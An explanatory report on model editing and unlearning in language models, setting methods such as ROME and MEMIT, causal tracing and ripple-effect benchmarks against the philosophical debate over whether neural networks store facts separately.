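# Model editing and unlearning as tests of whether neural networks store facts separately

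## What does it mean to say that a network stores its facts separately?

Model editing and unlearning both change what a language model knows after training. In model editing, researchers alter the trained model, usually its weights, so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact. In unlearning, they process the model further so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Either can work cleanly only if a network can gain or lose one piece of knowledge while the rest stays the same. Philosophers were already debating whether networks can do this by 1990, using examples small enough to draw on a page, and their debate is still the clearest account of the issue.

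### Weights, hidden units and training

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. In the standard layout, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes, input units receive the information, output units give the result, and hidden units lie in between. Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that measures its strength. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of the connection it arrived on, adds up the products, usually adds a constant of its own called a bias, and puts the total through a simple function, for instance one that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. For a unit $j$ with incoming signals $x_i$:

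$$a_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

All the units compute much the same function, so whatever a network knows must lie in its weights and biases.

Training sets those numbers. The usual method, backpropagation, starts from random weights. It feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired output, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, typically over hundreds of thousands of rounds. Nobody decides which weight will carry which piece of information, and the result is often hard to interpret. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. NETtalk came to distinguish consonants from vowels through two characteristic patterns of activity, each spread across all the hidden units, rather than through a consonant unit and a vowel unit. Researchers call this a distributed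 representation.

Most language models today are transformers, which are much larger networks with the same basic ingredients. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists up through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to a token's list. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. Its feed-forward part, also called an MLP, works on one token's list at a time. It is a small network of the kind just described, with one table of weights leading into a row of hidden units and another leading out. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found evidence that the feed-forward parts in the middle of the stack play a large role when a model recalls a fact about a named subject.

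A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, and this standing belief differs from a passing thought with the same content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies the distinction to networks, where standing attitudes would lie in the weights and active ones in the activations (the values that the units take while the network processes a particular input). Editing and unlearning mostly target the weights, and therefore standing attitudes.

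### A fact, an edit and an unlearning run

Researchers who edit models usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" becomes (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). If a model has learned the fact, it completes a prompt containing the subject and relation with the object. An edit changes the object that the model gives for the same prompt. For example, Meng and colleagues changed the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris.

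The triple is a notation for facts and doesn't imply that a network stores them in that form. *EvoEdit* (2025), a more recent paper on editing methods, uses the example of changing who the model names as head of Tesla. It treats the whole phrase "CEO of Tesla" as the subject and "is" as the relation, but Tesla could equally be the subject and "CEO" the relation. Neither choice shows whether anything in the weights is divided the same way.

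Unlike editing, unlearning doesn't require a new answer to replace the old one, and it typically targets a whole body of knowledge with vague boundaries rather than a single sentence. Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a particular toxin while preserving its ability to answer ordinary chemistry questions. The developer might collect some texts about the toxin and some about the chemistry worth keeping, then train the model further so that it does worse on the toxin texts and no worse on the others.

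Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, describe editing as "essentially belief revision", a problem philosophers have worked on for decades without settling. This description presupposes that the model contains something like beliefs that can be revised one at a time.

### Henry's keys and Clouseau's inference

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) posed the classic challenge to that picture in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argue that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires, is committed to what they call propositional modularity. This is the thesis that beliefs are functionally discrete states, each with its own content and its own causal role in producing other beliefs and, in the end, behaviour.

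The argument rests mainly on two examples. In the first, Henry wakes from a nap and has completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, though he has forgotten nothing else. We may doubt that this happened, but we understand what it would mean for Henry to lose exactly one belief.

Ramsey and colleagues add sensible qualifications. Henry could not have had the belief at all without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators, and on learning where the keys are he may or may not also conclude that they are not in his jacket. Folk psychology even allows him to have known for years that the keys are in the refrigerator and still to be hunting for them in the bedroom. Egan (1995) adds a further qualification in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he has unplugged something and that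 nobody can ring him. Strictly, then, beliefs are lost in small clusters, so "one at a time" has to mean something like "one at a time, along with whatever must be gained or lost with it". This looser reading is the fair standard for a network.

The other example concerns inference. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would let him work out that the butler is lying. According to common sense, if he does work it out, there is a fact about whether he used the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. He may have known for months that the hotel was closed and still not used that belief on this occasion. So a belief must be something a person can hold without using it every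 time it is relevant.

Older models of memory fit this picture easily. In a semantic network, a type of model from the psychology of the early 1970s, each remembered proposition is a node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Removing the node and links for "cats have paws" deletes that proposition and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. One can also ask which propositions a given search activated, and the one about paws may not be among them.

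### Network A and Network B

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network for which, they argue, none of this holds. Network A has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, it has 73 parameters (68 weights and 5 biases). They trained it to classify sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true ("Dogs have fur") and six false ("Fish have legs"). Each input was a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

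Network A now has the information that dogs have fur, in the sense that its output for that proposition is close to 1. Many weights, several biases and the hidden units all contribute to that output, and they also contribute to the outputs about fleas, fins and gills. For example, all sixteen input codes begin with two ones, so the four weights leading out of the first input unit affect every output, and one cannot label any of them "dogs have fur". In this report, superposed storage means that many facts are stored in the same weights and each weight contributes to many facts. With separate storage, each fact would have a part or state that someone could change or remove without altering the other facts.

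Network A also gave correct answers on propositions outside its training set, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. It produced these answers with weights that training had set to fit other propositions, which is a problem for the view that a network stores each fact in its own compartment.

Network B had the same training plus a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the added node. The differences between A and B are, in the paper's words, "many and widespread", and no group of them corresponds to the extra proposition. Ramsey and colleagues add that networks trained on slightly longer or shorter lists will also differ from one another, although all of them have the information that dogs have fur. In terms of weights and units, they argue, these networks have nothing in common that would make them a natural kind,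 whereas folk psychology treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind.

I think the comparison of A with B is weaker than it looks, because two training runs can end with very different weights for reasons unrelated to the seventeenth proposition. The comparison doesn't show how small a change to Network A itself would have been enough to add that proposition.

### The erasure objection

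Ramsey, Stich and Garon considered the closely related objection that trained networks might have functionally discrete storage that is very hard to see. A computer running a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across memory addresses with complicated links between them, so a person reading the raw memory would struggle to locate any sentence. Each sentence is still stored discretely, because someone who knew enough about the system could erase it and leave the others untouched.

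In reply, they concede that they have no argument that comes close to ruling out a hidden code of this kind, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. They insist only that the burden of proof lies with the critic, because the mere possibility of such a code is no reason to believe it exists.

This exchange makes the philosophical thesis testable. Trying to change one fact and then checking the others might settle whether a discrete code exists, which inspecting the weights will not do. In 1990 there was little to try this on, but the codes printed for Network A allow two small exercises on paper, which give different results.

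Start with adding a fact. The code for "eggs" switches on the ninth and tenth input units, which are off in all sixteen of the original propositions. One can therefore change the four weights leading out of the ninth unit as much as one likes without moving any of the sixteen trained answers at all. The right choice of those four numbers makes the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they respond to "Fish have fins", and the output then goes above 0.9. So Network A could have acquired the seventeenth proposition through a change to four numbers, with no retraining and no damage to what it had learned. (The same four numbers would also make the network treat "Dogs have eggs" like "Dogs have fins", and so call it false. The addition is private to eggs, and it settles more than the one proposition about fish.)

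Now try to remove "Dogs have fur". Its code, unit by unit, equals the code for "Dogs have fleas" plus the code for "Dogs have fins" minus the code for "Dogs have legs". Write $s$ for the total that reaches a given hidden unit, bias included. Then, whatever the weights are,

$$s(\text{fur}) = s(\text{fleas}) + s(\text{fins}) - s(\text{legs})$$

No change to the weights or biases of the hidden units can shift the total for fur without changing at least one of the other three totals. The network might still classify those three the same way, since an output can drift from 0.97 to 0.93 and still count as "true".

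These are toy cases with hand-made codes, and I wouldn't infer much from them about a model with billions of weights. But they show that even for 73 numbers, there may be no single answer to whether a network's facts can be changed one at a time, because it depends on the fact and on how much of its machinery other facts share.

### What the argument claims, and about whom

The 1990 thesis is that if networks of this kind turn out to be the right account of human memory, then beliefs as common sense conceives them do not exist, just as phlogiston does not. Philosophers call this conclusion eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that the condition is true, and they say their thesis holds by default if it is false. The condition is also quite demanding. The networks must spread their information widely over weights and biases, their hidden units must have no straightforward symbolic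 interpretation, and the theorist must offer them as models of cognition itself, in competition with semantic networks, and not merely as an account of how cognition is implemented.

Critics doubted that human memory could be anything like this. One of them objected that we can tell Henry where the keys are and he remembers it, whereas a network would need massive retraining to take in one new proposition. Model edits, such as the one that made a network place the Space Needle in Paris, now try to get a network to take in a single proposition without that retraining.

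We can ask how GPT stores facts without deciding whether it is a good theory of the human mind, or whether it has a mind. Chalmers, who cites the 1990 paper as a classic discussion of whether such systems have beliefs, points out that less loaded words such as "models" and "goals" will often serve just as well. The 1990 paper's claim about storage also applies to language models, but its eliminativist conclusion does not automatically follow, and philosophers have since disputed whether it followed even in the human case (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* surveys the replies).

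### Three senses of "separately"

The 1990 argument conflates several meanings of the claim that facts are stored separately. It helps to distinguish them, because an experiment can support one without testing another.

Facts are stored **in separate places** if each has some part of the network to itself. That part need not be compact. The word processor may store a sentence in forty scattered fragments, but no other sentence uses those forty addresses. Scattered facts can therefore still be stored separately. Sharing does count against separate storage, and the facts in Network A share weights.

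A fact is **separately changeable** if some intervention alters it and leaves the others as they were, apart from those that ought to change with it. A fact with its own place in the network would normally be separately changeable. But a separately changeable fact need not have its own place, because a coordinated change to many shared weights might have side effects that cancel out everywhere except at the target. Egan makes a similar point against the 1990 argument, and mentions a very simple distributed network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation even though no discrete part realises it.

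Facts are **separately active as causes** if one can contribute to an outcome on a given occasion while another does not, as with Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train. Ramsey and colleagues were firmest in arguing that networks lack this property. Some critics had proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity that this input produces across the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last for years and a person has many at once, whereas a network has at most one pattern of activity at a time, and only while it is processing something. Other critics proposed that the belief is the lasting *disposition* to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues objected that these dispositions all rest on the same weights, so nothing would count as the hotel disposition being active while the train disposition was not.

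Editing and unlearning most directly test whether facts are separately changeable. If someone edits a fact and everything that should stay the same does, then that fact was separately changeable, even if nobody knows where it was stored. Other evidence would be needed to show that the fact had its own location, or that it can be inactive while related facts are active.

A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. A word processor stores sentences separately, but only someone who knows their addresses can erase one cleanly. A clumsy attempt would garble half the document and show nothing about how the text was stored. So when an edit goes wrong, someone who believes a network stores its facts separately can always blame the editing method. That defence is reasonable for any one method, but it becomes less reasonable as very different methods go wrong in the same way.

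## What should an edit do if facts are stored separately?

An edit can fail because of the editing method or because of how the network stores facts. To tell which, we need to know how the method changes the weights and what results to expect from each kind of storage. Much of the research on editing builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues used to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME computes what a chosen layer should output when the model processes the subject's name, then changes one weight matrix in that layer to produce that output.

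### Picking a layer

Meng and colleagues picked the layer with a procedure they call causal tracing, which runs the model three times on one prompt. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes much less likely. In the last run, they start from the same noisy input but restore the clean run's activations at one token and layer, then let the rest of the computation proceed. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carried information that the model needed for its answer.

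They did this for 1,000 facts known to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring activations helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model's answer comes from there, and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring the state of that subject token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. To see which component was responsible, they restored ten neighbouring layers of one component at a time. At the subject's last token, the feed-forward parts recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention parts only 1.6.

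This pattern holds on average but has exceptions. For a prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". Still, Meng and colleagues took the pattern as evidence that feed-forward parts in the middle layers take in an encoding of the subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

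### A matrix as a memory

ROME treats the second of the two weight matrices in a feed-forward layer, $W$, as a memory that maps keys to values, and leaves the first matrix unchanged. The key $k$ is the vector of hidden-unit activations at the last token of the subject's name. The value $v = Wk$ is the vector that the layer adds to that token's representation. On this view, the key identifies the subject and the value contains the information the layer adds about it.

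So the memory has one entry per subject, not one per fact. The Space Needle's city and height share a key, so an edit that changes one must preserve the other in the new value. The stored associations are also directional. Meng and colleagues report that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and that changing both takes two edits.

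To get the subject's key, $k_*$, they run the model on the name preceded by each of 50 short random texts and average the activations. To get the new value, $v_*$, they keep the weights fixed and search for a list of numbers that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the layer's normal output. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after the edit changes its city.

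The last step writes the new pair into the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here $W$ is the old matrix and $\hat{W}$ the new one. The superscript $T$ swaps rows and columns. $C = KK^{T}$ summarises the other keys in the memory, which are the columns of $K$, and $C^{-1}$ is its inverse. Nobody has a list of the keys that a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the gap between the value they want and the value the layer currently gives. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly. If $W$ was already the best fit to the old keys and values, ROME's $\hat{W}$ changes the values of the other keys least, measured by total squared change, among all the matrices that satisfy this condition.

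The edit is called "rank-one" because, for any other key $k$, it changes the layer's output by a multiple of the same vector $\Lambda$. The multiplier is $(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k$. If it is zero for some subject, the edit does not change the layer's response to that subject. At the edited layer, this one number per subject therefore determines all collateral change (change in facts that should have stayed the same).

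ROME does well by its own measures. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert, and made 7,500 of these edits to GPT-2 XL, each starting from the original model. After editing, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. They also tested neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is still correct, such as other things in Seattle. The correct answer was more probable than the inserted one for 75.4% of these, compared with 78.1% before editing. When they instead trained one layer on the new statement in the ordinary way, that figure fell to 40.4%. This test only checks which of the two answers is more probable, so it would miss any change too small to reverse their order.

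*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. For each fact, MEMIT first computes the total change that a block of layers should produce. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the block is layers 3 to 8. MEMIT then works up through the block, giving each layer a roughly equal portion of that change and solving one least-squares problem per layer for all the facts together.

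After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, the figures were 21.0% and 0.9%. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still treats MEMIT as the representative method of its type.

### Two edits and a bystander

A very small memory shows how edits that look harmless one at a time can add up to an error. Let each value be a single number, so that $W$ is a row of weights. A positive output means "true" and a negative one means "false". Let every key have length 1, meaning that its squared entries sum to 1. The overlap of two keys is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Identical keys overlap by 1 and orthogonal (perpendicular) keys by 0.

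Suppose facts 1 and 2 both have an output of 1 and their keys overlap by 0.3. Someone wants to change fact 1 from $+1$ to $-1$ with the smallest possible update to the weights, which is to add $-2k_1$ to $W$. (This is ROME's formula with $C$ left out.) The outputs change by

$$-2\,(k_1 \cdot k_1) = -2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -2\,(k_1 \cdot k_2) = -2 \times 0.3 = -0.6$$

The edit changes the output for fact 1 to $-1$, as intended, but it also lowers the output for fact 2 from 1 to 0.4. Fact 2's output is still positive, so someone checking only the answers would find nothing wrong.

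A second edit of the same kind now changes fact 3, whose key is orthogonal to the first key and also overlaps the key of fact 2 by 0.3. Fact 1 stays at $-1$. Fact 2 drops by another 0.6, to $-0.2$, and is now wrong, although nobody edited it and neither edit alone would have made it wrong. If the second overlap had been $-0.3$, the second edit would have returned fact 2 to 1.

### A clean edit to overlapping facts

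Fact 2 suffered because the update ran straight along the first key. A better update can avoid this even though the keys overlap. Take a memory with only two weights, and let the keys be $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.3, 0.954)$, which again overlap by 0.3. For both outputs to be 1, the weights must be $(1, 0.734)$. Now update along the direction $u = (1, -0.314)$ instead of along $k_1$:

$$u \cdot k_1 = 1, \qquad u \cdot k_2 = 0.3 - 0.314 \times 0.954 \approx 0$$

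Adding $-2u$ changes the weights to $(-1, 1.362)$, which moves fact 1 to $-1$ and leaves fact 2 at 1. The two facts share the first weight, and fact 1 has no weight of its own, yet the edit leaves fact 2 unchanged because the changes in the two weights cancel in their effect on it. ROME's formula finds the same direction if $C$ is built from exactly these two keys, since $C^{-1}k_1$ then equals $(1, -0.314)$.

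The clean update is only about 5% larger than the smallest one, but with an overlap of 0.95 it would have to be about three times as large. A clean update still exists whenever the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

With two weights, at most two keys can be linearly independent. If we add a fact with the key $(0.954, 0.3)$, which equals $0.860\,k_1 + 0.314\,k_2$, its output must be 0.860 times that of fact 1 plus 0.314 times that of fact 2. This output is 1.17 before the edit and $-0.55$ after the clean edit, so the added fact changes from true to false. No other update can avoid this, because the outputs wanted for facts 1 and 2 determine both weights.

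The same was true of "Dogs have fur" in Network A, the small network of Ramsey, Stich and Garon. The problem can arise even when facts don't outnumber dimensions. Network A had sixteen input units for sixteen propositions, yet the codes for fur, fleas, fins and legs were dependent on one another.

Overlapping storage can therefore pass the erasure test as long as the keys stay independent, but it must start to fail once there are more facts than dimensions. In the two-weight memory, an edit could change fact 1 alone even though that fact was not stored in its own place.

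The direction $(1, -0.314)$ depends on which other facts are in the memory, which counts against treating it as a separate place for fact 1, even one described in unusual coordinates. If the second key had been $(0.3, -0.954)$, the clean direction would have been $(1, 0.314)$, even with the key and value of fact 1 unchanged. The address of a sentence in a word processor does not depend in this way on the content of the other sentences.

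### How much do real keys overlap?

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured the corresponding quantity in language models. Write $u_i = C^{-1}k_i$ for the direction along which ROME would edit subject $i$. The fraction of the change that also reaches subject $j$ is then

$$\frac{u_i \cdot k_j}{u_i \cdot k_i}$$

In the two-key memory, this fraction is 0.3 without $C$ and zero with it. Hu and colleagues computed it for every pair among 128 subjects in eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. In every layer of every model, the fraction was nonzero for some pairs. Most values were close to zero and a few were large, and larger models tended to have less overlap.

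The most striking pair was Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, both native Russian speakers. The pair's value was above 0.95 in the first layer of four models, and it reached 1.00 in GPT-J. An edit to that layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's to French.

Hu and colleagues conclude that an edit cannot be lossless if keys overlap in this sense. That holds for ROME's formula, but a different update might do better. A layer with thousands of hidden units has room for 128 independent keys, and if the keys are independent, some update changes one subject and spares the other 127. Methods for protecting other facts try to find such updates. But if the two Vladimirs have practically identical keys, no change to that matrix can separate them.

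It is less clear whether a whole model has spare capacity. In GPT-2 XL, each of these matrices takes its input from 6,400 hidden units, so at most 6,400 keys can be independent. CounterFact alone has 20,391 subjects, so one layer couldn't hold an independent entry for each. But GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and an answer can stay the same despite some drift, so the limit on one layer doesn't show that the whole model lacks capacity.

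### Predictions

There are now three hypotheses to compare. The network may store its facts separately. It may store them in superposition with spare capacity, so that the keys overlap but stay independent. Or it may store them in superposition with no spare capacity, so that some keys are weighted sums of others. Experiments on edited models measure collateral change, carry-through and residue. Carry-through is the change an edit causes in facts that follow from the edited one, and residue is information about the old fact that remains in the weights.

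| | Carry-through | Collateral change | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate storage** | Depends on how the model produces the consequence | None, after any number of edits | None, unless the model has a second copy |
| **Superposed, room to spare** | Same | Grows with overlap under the smallest update; none under a clean one | None after a clean update; traces in overlapping facts after a crude one |
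| **Superposed, full** | Same | Some under every update that changes a dependent fact | Likely, because other facts partly fix the old answer |
| **Does it tell the hypotheses apart?** | **No** | **Yes**, if researchers try both crude and careful updates | **Partly**: a second copy would leave residue too |

Carry-through doesn't help distinguish the three hypotheses, because it depends on how the model answers, however it stores its facts. Suppose someone edits a model to put the Space Needle in Paris, then asks which country it is in. If the model first retrieves the city and then that city's country, it should now say France. If it instead learned "The Space Needle is in the United States" as a separate fact, that fact can survive the edit under any of the hypotheses. Overlap between facts, which researchers can estimate by comparing the weight changes that training on each fact would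 produce, may cause the edit to change some related facts too, but these aren't necessarily the ones that logically follow from it.

Collateral changes to other facts are more informative. If facts are stored separately, their keys don't overlap, and even the smallest update that changes one fact leaves the others intact. Damage that increases with overlap is therefore evidence against separate storage. If a more careful update removes the damage, the memory had spare capacity, but if the damage persists under very different methods, the memory is probably full.

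The prediction about residue comes from the dependence between keys. In the full two-weight memory, retraining fact 2 and the added fact to their old outputs would also restore fact 1, because those two outputs determine both weights.

All these predictions assume that the edit changes the stored record, meaning the weights from which the model was getting the old answer. An edit might instead leave those weights alone and add a stronger signal somewhere else. Traces of the old fact would then remain even if facts are stored separately, and any consequence that the model works out from the old record would stay the same. If nothing else changed, that would show only that the added signal had no effect beyond the edited fact.

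### Does the edit act on the stored record?

If a network stores facts separately, an edit should work best at the layer where the fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they computed a tracing effect by restoring the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers and measuring what share of the probability lost to noise returned. They then applied ROME separately at nine different layers and gave each edit a rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

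Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Some appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Yet editing layer 6 with ROME gave an average rewrite score of 99%. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at that layer was $-0.13$, so edits did very slightly worse on facts that tracing placed there. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

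Hase and colleagues also tested how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

Tracing may have had almost nothing to predict in this test. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so edits at any one layer differed little from fact to fact, and much of the 94.7% may reflect the failure of the last layer. Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with four other editing problems and three other methods. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It was no real help even in erasing a fact by making the true answer less likely, where knowing the fact's location ought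 to be especially useful.

The original ROME study found that tracing and editing agreed well, but it compared averages over many facts. On average, edits work best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing effects are also large. However, the best layer for editing a particular fact can't be inferred from that fact's trace.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model accumulates at others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits the earlier conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. If their suggestion is right, a successful edit may leave the original record of the fact unchanged.

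*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that looks like such an override. Before editing, GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and a sign of that answer first appeared among its ten most likely next words at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the most likely next word from layer 24 on, fifteen layers earlier. Benz and colleagues infer that the model does not process the new fact as it processed the old one. But this is a single example, and ROME searches for a value that makes the new answer as probable as possible. An answer boosted that strongly might appear early even if the edit had overwritten the old record.

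In the same study, tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three wordings was used. The weak correlation may therefore come partly from tracing being a poor measure of location, and not only from edits that bypass the record.

Later studies mostly support the practical conclusion that tracing is a poor way to choose a layer to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirms this on other models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. They found that the best layers for editing overlapped with those picked out by tracing but did not match them exactly, so they chose the layers by trying them.

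In contrast, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits work better at the layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. That comparison also uses average effects, so it doesn't contradict the result for individual facts.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows where something is stored, using truthfulness instead of single facts. Earlier work had picked out certain attention heads (the parallel units within a layer's attention part) as the location of truthfulness, and adjusting them changed how truthful the model's output was. But the best possible adjustment to 16 randomly chosen heads was often just as effective. So even an edit that works perfectly at the expected location is weak evidence that anything is stored there, unless the same kind of edit fails elsewhere.

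## Why does an edit often fail to reach the facts that follow from it?

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still output "the United States" when asked which country the tower is in. The usual tests would miss this error because they check only the new answer, rewordings of the prompt, and facts about other subjects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the first systematic benchmark of whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it.

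### Six checks on each edit

In their main example, Cohen and colleagues give the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and list what should and shouldn't change as a result.

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Nicholas has Prince as a sibling, since the relation runs both ways |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's profession |
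| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | "Prince Roger Nelson" also has Nicholas as a sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

The top four rows measure carry-through and the bottom two measure collateral change, so an average over all six mixes two kinds of failure.

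Cohen and colleagues built the edits from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples. They used 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. For the random and popular facts, they swapped the true object for another of the same type, so an edit might make London the capital of France. They then used hand-written rules and templates for 54 relations to generate about 19 to 27 test queries per edit.

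They scored an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly, and kept only queries for which the model could already supply the relevant facts. For instance, before asking about a person's new siblings, they checked that the model could name the new parent's other children. In the models whose weights they edited, between 29% and 87% of queries passed this filter. Failures on the remaining queries are therefore hard to attribute to an unsuccessful edit or to missing facts.

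The test covered three editing methods, ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training update into a more local one. Average accuracy over the six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, but other results varied widely. With ROME on GPT-J, for example, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for random subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones.

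Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular subjects are harder because more facts have to change with them. Another possible reason is that the training text describes a famous person's family many times, so the model has learned many of the consequences directly and doesn't have to work them out from the edited fact.

They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. So the models could often work out a consequence when the new fact was in the prompt, and many of ROME's failures can't be due to a general inability to reason.

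### Do newer models and methods do better?

The models in that comparison date from 2019 to early 2023, and ROME did better on the larger ones. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on the popular subjects and found that logical generalization was still poor. MEMIT installed 99.8% of the edited facts, but the edited model got 18.6% of their logical consequences right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 19.2% of the consequences right. Llama 3 at this size is itself small and dated by the standards of 2026, so these figures don't settle how the largest current models would behave.

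Park, Kim and Jo (2025) compared MEMIT, AlphaEdit and their own method, SUIT, on 100 single edits from the same popular set. AlphaEdit restricts its updates to protect other facts, and SUIT confines an edit to directions specific to the subject and the answer.

| Accuracy | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Compositionality I | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
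| Compositionality II | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject aliasing | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Preservation | 7.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

An editing method can preserve one kind of existing fact and still fail to carry the edit over to related questions. When an edit added a new value, such as another sibling or award, AlphaEdit kept every tested value that was supposed to remain. But it got only 59.7% of the same subjects' other relations right, and it never carried an edit over to a question that described the subject indirectly, for example as "the founder of Paisley Park Records".

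The row of zeros may partly reflect how the queries were selected, since three different methods all scored exactly zero, while ROME averaged 37.7% on this criterion with GPT-2 in 2023. MEMIT's 13.1% on aliases is also far below the 75.7% that Dong and colleagues measured for it on Llama 3.

The best recent scores come from methods that don't rely on an edit spreading to the facts that follow from it. Dong and colleagues mined Wikidata for rules, such as that a person's mother is usually their father's spouse. When an edit changes someone's father, they query the model for the new father's spouse and then edit the mother as well. This raised MEMIT's logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%, but the share of original edits that succeeded fell from 99.8% to 90.0%.

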